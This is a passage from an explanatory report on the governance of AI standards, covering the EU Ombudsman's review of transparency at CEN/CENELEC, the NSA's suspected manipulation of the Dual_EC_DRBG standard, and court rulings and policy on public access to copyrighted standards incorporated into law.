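| Make consultants declare their interests and name their clients | The expert-group rules on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies, whose expertise the committee needs |
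| Publish minutes and working documents | These papers are not part of EU law, and releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests |
| Balance the interests represented | The questionnaire shows a non-industry majority, the EU funds outside groups, and companies belong at the centre because they are the main users |

CEN and CENELEC said they had already done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and the union newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

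The Commission makes a reasonable point about conflicts of interest but answers only part of the request. Barring AI companies would remove people who know how the systems work, but a consultant could name a client and stay on the committee. The Commission's answer on affiliations is weaker, because it requires CEN and CENELEC to report on whether the right groups are represented but has no list to check their reports against.

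In April 2026 Anjinho wrote again. The letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring role but said that important transparency issues remained. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that the public could see finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether this extended to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting to establish what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

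Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three grounds: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it, and it was working to increase civil society participation. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

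The decision clears the Commission but does not cover JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC are outside the Ombudsman's remit. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and they came six weeks after it had cited EN 18286, the first standard they might have affected.

Consumer groups want standards bodies to decide less. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, proposes that the Commission's internal review board check that each proposed product law does not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. It also proposes that these laws be detailed enough to leave little room for interpretation. Lawmakers would then set more of the limits themselves, as the regulator does in the sketch rule for hiring systems.

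### When a government steers the standard

Governments also take part in standards committees and, like companies, have their own interests. The best-known case of suspected government manipulation involved NIST.

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys. In 2006 NIST published Special Publication 800-90, later renamed 800-90A, which recommended four methods of generating these numbers. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. The international standard ISO/IEC 18031 also included Dual_EC_DRBG.

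Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Software can add a point to itself *s* times to get another point, *sP*, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from *sP* to *s*. The generator starts with a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

1. It replaces *s* with the horizontal coordinate of *sP*.
2. It calculates *sQ* with the new *s*, takes the horizontal coordinate, removes 16 bits and outputs the rest.

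The method is unsafe if someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can take one output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits and so recover *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* then gives

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

and the horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret number. From then on, the person can predict every output, and so the keys that the software makes from them.

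Whoever chose *P* and *Q* could have picked *d* first, and the standard did not show how the points had been chosen. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the problem at a conference in 2007 but did not accuse anyone of knowing *d*. NIST kept the generator in the standard, which already contained an optional procedure for making new points.

In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The *Times* reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness and had pushed the standard through the international committee, eventually becoming the standard's only editor. Nobody has published *d*, so the allegation rests on the memos and the unexplained points. Most cryptographers found this evidence convincing, partly because the generator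 was much slower than the alternatives and had few advantages over them.

NIST said it would not deliberately weaken a standard. Within days it advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the publication for comment. It dropped the generator from a new draft in April 2014 and from the final text in June 2015.

NIST also asked outside experts to review how it develops cryptographic standards. The experts reported in July 2014 that NIST needed more cryptographers of its own and the ability to assess the NSA's advice and reject it where necessary. In 2016 NIST published a formal description of its process, which commits it to principles such as transparency, openness, balance and integrity. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

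The international committee put ISO/IEC 18031 to a vote of national bodies, but this did not prevent the problem. A vote is a poor safeguard when few voters can evaluate the mathematics and nobody has to justify the constants. An AI regulator could ask a standards body where each threshold, test set and exemption came from, and who proposed it.

A weakened AI management standard might be harder to detect than a weakened cryptographic one. Shumow and Ferguson could find the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG because the whole method was public and they could prove what knowledge of *d* would allow. If a company or government persuades a committee to change "shall" to "should", the finished text contains no evidence of the motive, and only the minutes might show who asked. The White House's instruction to remove subjects from NIST's AI framework was less worrying in that respect, because it was public.

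### Why the texts cost money

Anyone can download the NIST framework for free, but ISO/IEC 42001 costs about 200 Swiss francs. ISO and its national members rely on sales and membership fees to pay for staff, meetings and editing. They do not pay the experts who write the text, whose employers usually cover their time and travel. Copyright lets the standards bodies charge for copies and stop others from giving them away.

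The price of a standard is a minor business expense for a company that chooses to follow it. It becomes a public issue when the standard is binding, because companies then have to buy the document to find out what the law requires. They may need to buy several, since standards often refer to one another. The price also affects the people the rule is meant to protect. A job applicant rejected by Firm B's hiring system could not check the firm's duties under the sketch rule without buying ISO/IEC 42001 or finding a copy to consult.

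#### US court rulings

American courts have long held that nobody can own the law, but they disagree about what this means for a privately written text that a law adopts. Peter Veeck bought a model building code and posted it online as the law of two small Texas towns that had adopted it. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that he could do so because the code entered the public domain as law when the towns enacted it.

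In *Veeck*, the court stressed that the organisation had written its code for governments to enact. It distinguished such codes from standards that a law merely refers to and that were written for other purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to the second kind, since ISO and IEC wrote it for organisations to adopt voluntarily. In 2024 the same court applied *Veeck* to Canadian model codes that Canadian law had incorporated.

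The Supreme Court took a different approach in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that puts legal materials online, had posted Georgia's official legal code with its annotations, which summarise court decisions and other sources. The Court held, five to four, that Georgia could not claim copyright in the annotations because their author was a body acting for the legislature. The test depends on who the author is and in what role they wrote the text, so it does not directly help with a standard written by a private committee.

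Public.Resource.Org had also posted hundreds of technical standards. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it in 2013, and the case lasted ten years. In September 2023 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that posting standards that agencies had incorporated by reference was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court considered four factors:

- Purpose: the non-profit earned nothing from the copies and wanted to tell people what the law was.
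- Nature of the work: a standard incorporated into law is factual and close to the law itself.
- Amount: copying the whole text was justified where the whole text had legal force.
- Effect on the market: the standards bodies had little evidence of lost sales, even though the copies had been online for years.

The lower court had found fair use for 184 of the 217 standards in dispute, but not for 32 whose posted versions no agency had incorporated. The edition a regulator incorporates therefore affects public access as well as compliance. If a regulator incorporated the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001, a non-profit would have a strong case for posting that edition, but not a later one.

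The ruling did not decide whether incorporation ends the copyright. It also concerned non-commercial copying, so a business that sells compliance software cannot be sure of the same protection. ASTM later sued UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online. In October 2024, a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to order UpCodes to remove ASTM's standards while the case continued, and ASTM appealed.

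Standards bodies have asked Congress to pass the Pro Codes Act, which would let a standard keep its copyright after a government incorporated it, as long as people could read it online free of charge. The bill could still prevent a non-profit from offering a version that people can search, copy or use with a screen reader. In July 2024 the House of Representatives voted 248 to 127 in favour, just short of the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure. Supporters reintroduced the bill in 2025.

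#### The EU ruling

In 2018, Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions in case C-588/21 P. It held that cited harmonised standards form part of EU law, and that people's interest in knowing the law outweighed the commercial harm.

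The judgment was about access to documents held by an EU institution, and the court did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards. ISO and IEC have since brought their own case against the Commission over the release of standards based on theirs.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the ruling covers a standard only after it is cited in the Official Journal. On that reasoning, people gained a right of access to EN 18286 in October 2026, when the Commission cited it. They have no such right to the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission has not cited for the AI Act, or to the drafts of the nine kinds of standards still to come. During a public enquiry, people can access a draft through their national standards body, but by then the committee has made most of its choices.

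The European ruling gives the public more access to standards than the American one. An EU resident can ask the Commission for the text, whereas the fair use ruling only protects an organisation that already has a copy and decides to post it.

### What "reasonably available" means

American agencies have to meet a looser test, because a standard can be "reasonably available" under section 552(a) without being free. OMB tells agencies to consider:

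- whether the standards body will provide a free version to read during the comment period;
- how much the standard costs, including any others it requires, and whether the people affected can afford it;
- how much access the public needs to judge the agency's programme;
- whether the agency can publish a free summary in plain language.

Many standards bodies offer limited free access as a compromise. ANSI runs a website where people can read some incorporated standards free of charge, including ISO 13485, the quality standard that the FDA adopted. Users have to register, and they cannot print or save the text. This is enough for looking up a clause but inconvenient for comparing editions or preparing a lawsuit.

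Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues for free access in *Private Control over Access to the Law* (2014). She argues that, besides the companies that must comply, neighbours of a pipeline and buyers of a crib need to know what a rule requires so that they can protect themselves, comment on changes and hold the agency responsible. In her view, charging these neighbours and buyers for the text also treats them as if the law were not their concern.

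Peter Strauss of Columbia University led the petition for free online access that the Office of the Federal Register rejected. In *Private Standards Organizations and Public Law* (2013), he objects to turning voluntary standards into binding law at all. He prefers something closer to the European method, in which a public text sets out the legal duty and the private standard is optional. A company could then comply without buying the standard, but it would have to show that its own method was good enough.

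Bremer, who also favours fixed references, defends the present system. She argues that agencies depend on standards bodies for expertise they could not afford to replace, and that a general requirement of free access could take away the income that pays for it. Agencies might then write their own standards, contrary to the 1995 Act, or keep using old ones. She wants agencies to negotiate free access with each standards body, and thinks what counts as "reasonably available" should depend on the circumstances.

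Pipeline regulation has partly tested these arguments. A law passed in January 2012 barred the federal pipeline safety agency from incorporating new standards unless the public could read them free of charge on the internet. In 2013, after concerns that the rule would block safety updates, Congress removed the reference to the internet and gave the agency more time. This supports Bremer's warning about rigid requirements. But several standards bodies agreed to make the pipeline standards free to read online and continued to publish them, which suggests that free reading access need not destroy their business.

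The evidence in the Public.Resource.Org case showed no clear losses to standards bodies after years of free copies. Standards bodies can still earn money from new editions, training and copies that companies can share internally. The risk of lost sales may be greater for ISO/IEC 42001 than for a building code, because a management standard is short and a company may need to read it closely only once.

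Mendelson's argument seems stronger for AI rules than for most technical standards. Usually only engineers need the dimensions of a pipe fitting, but workers, patients and applicants may all want to know what a company must do before an AI system makes decisions about them. These groups also have the fewest seats on the committees that write the standards.

### How NIST handled the price of FIPS 140-3

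NIST faced the same problem when it replaced its own freely available text with two ISO/IEC standards. Seven of the 17 respondents to its 2015 consultation objected to the price of the ISO/IEC standards.

NIST has since given out more than 150 copies of the ISO/IEC texts. This helps people who know about the offer, but under FIPS 140-2 anyone could read, quote and link to the requirements. NIST's own SP 800-140 series is still free, though parts of it make little sense without the ISO/IEC texts. For example, a reader can learn that NIST has added four items to an assertion but cannot see the rest of the test. The list of approved algorithms is more useful because readers can understand it without the ISO/IEC annex.

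Handing out copies is manageable for cryptographic modules, which only a small number of specialists build and test. A rule on AI in hiring could cover many thousands of employers and millions of applicants. The regulator would need free online access for everyone, and should negotiate it before adopting the standard, while it can still choose another text or write the requirements itself. Those alternatives would give ISO and IEC an incentive to agree. If they refused, the regulator could base its rule on NIST's framework, which is free to copy, and add the binding requirements the framework lacks.
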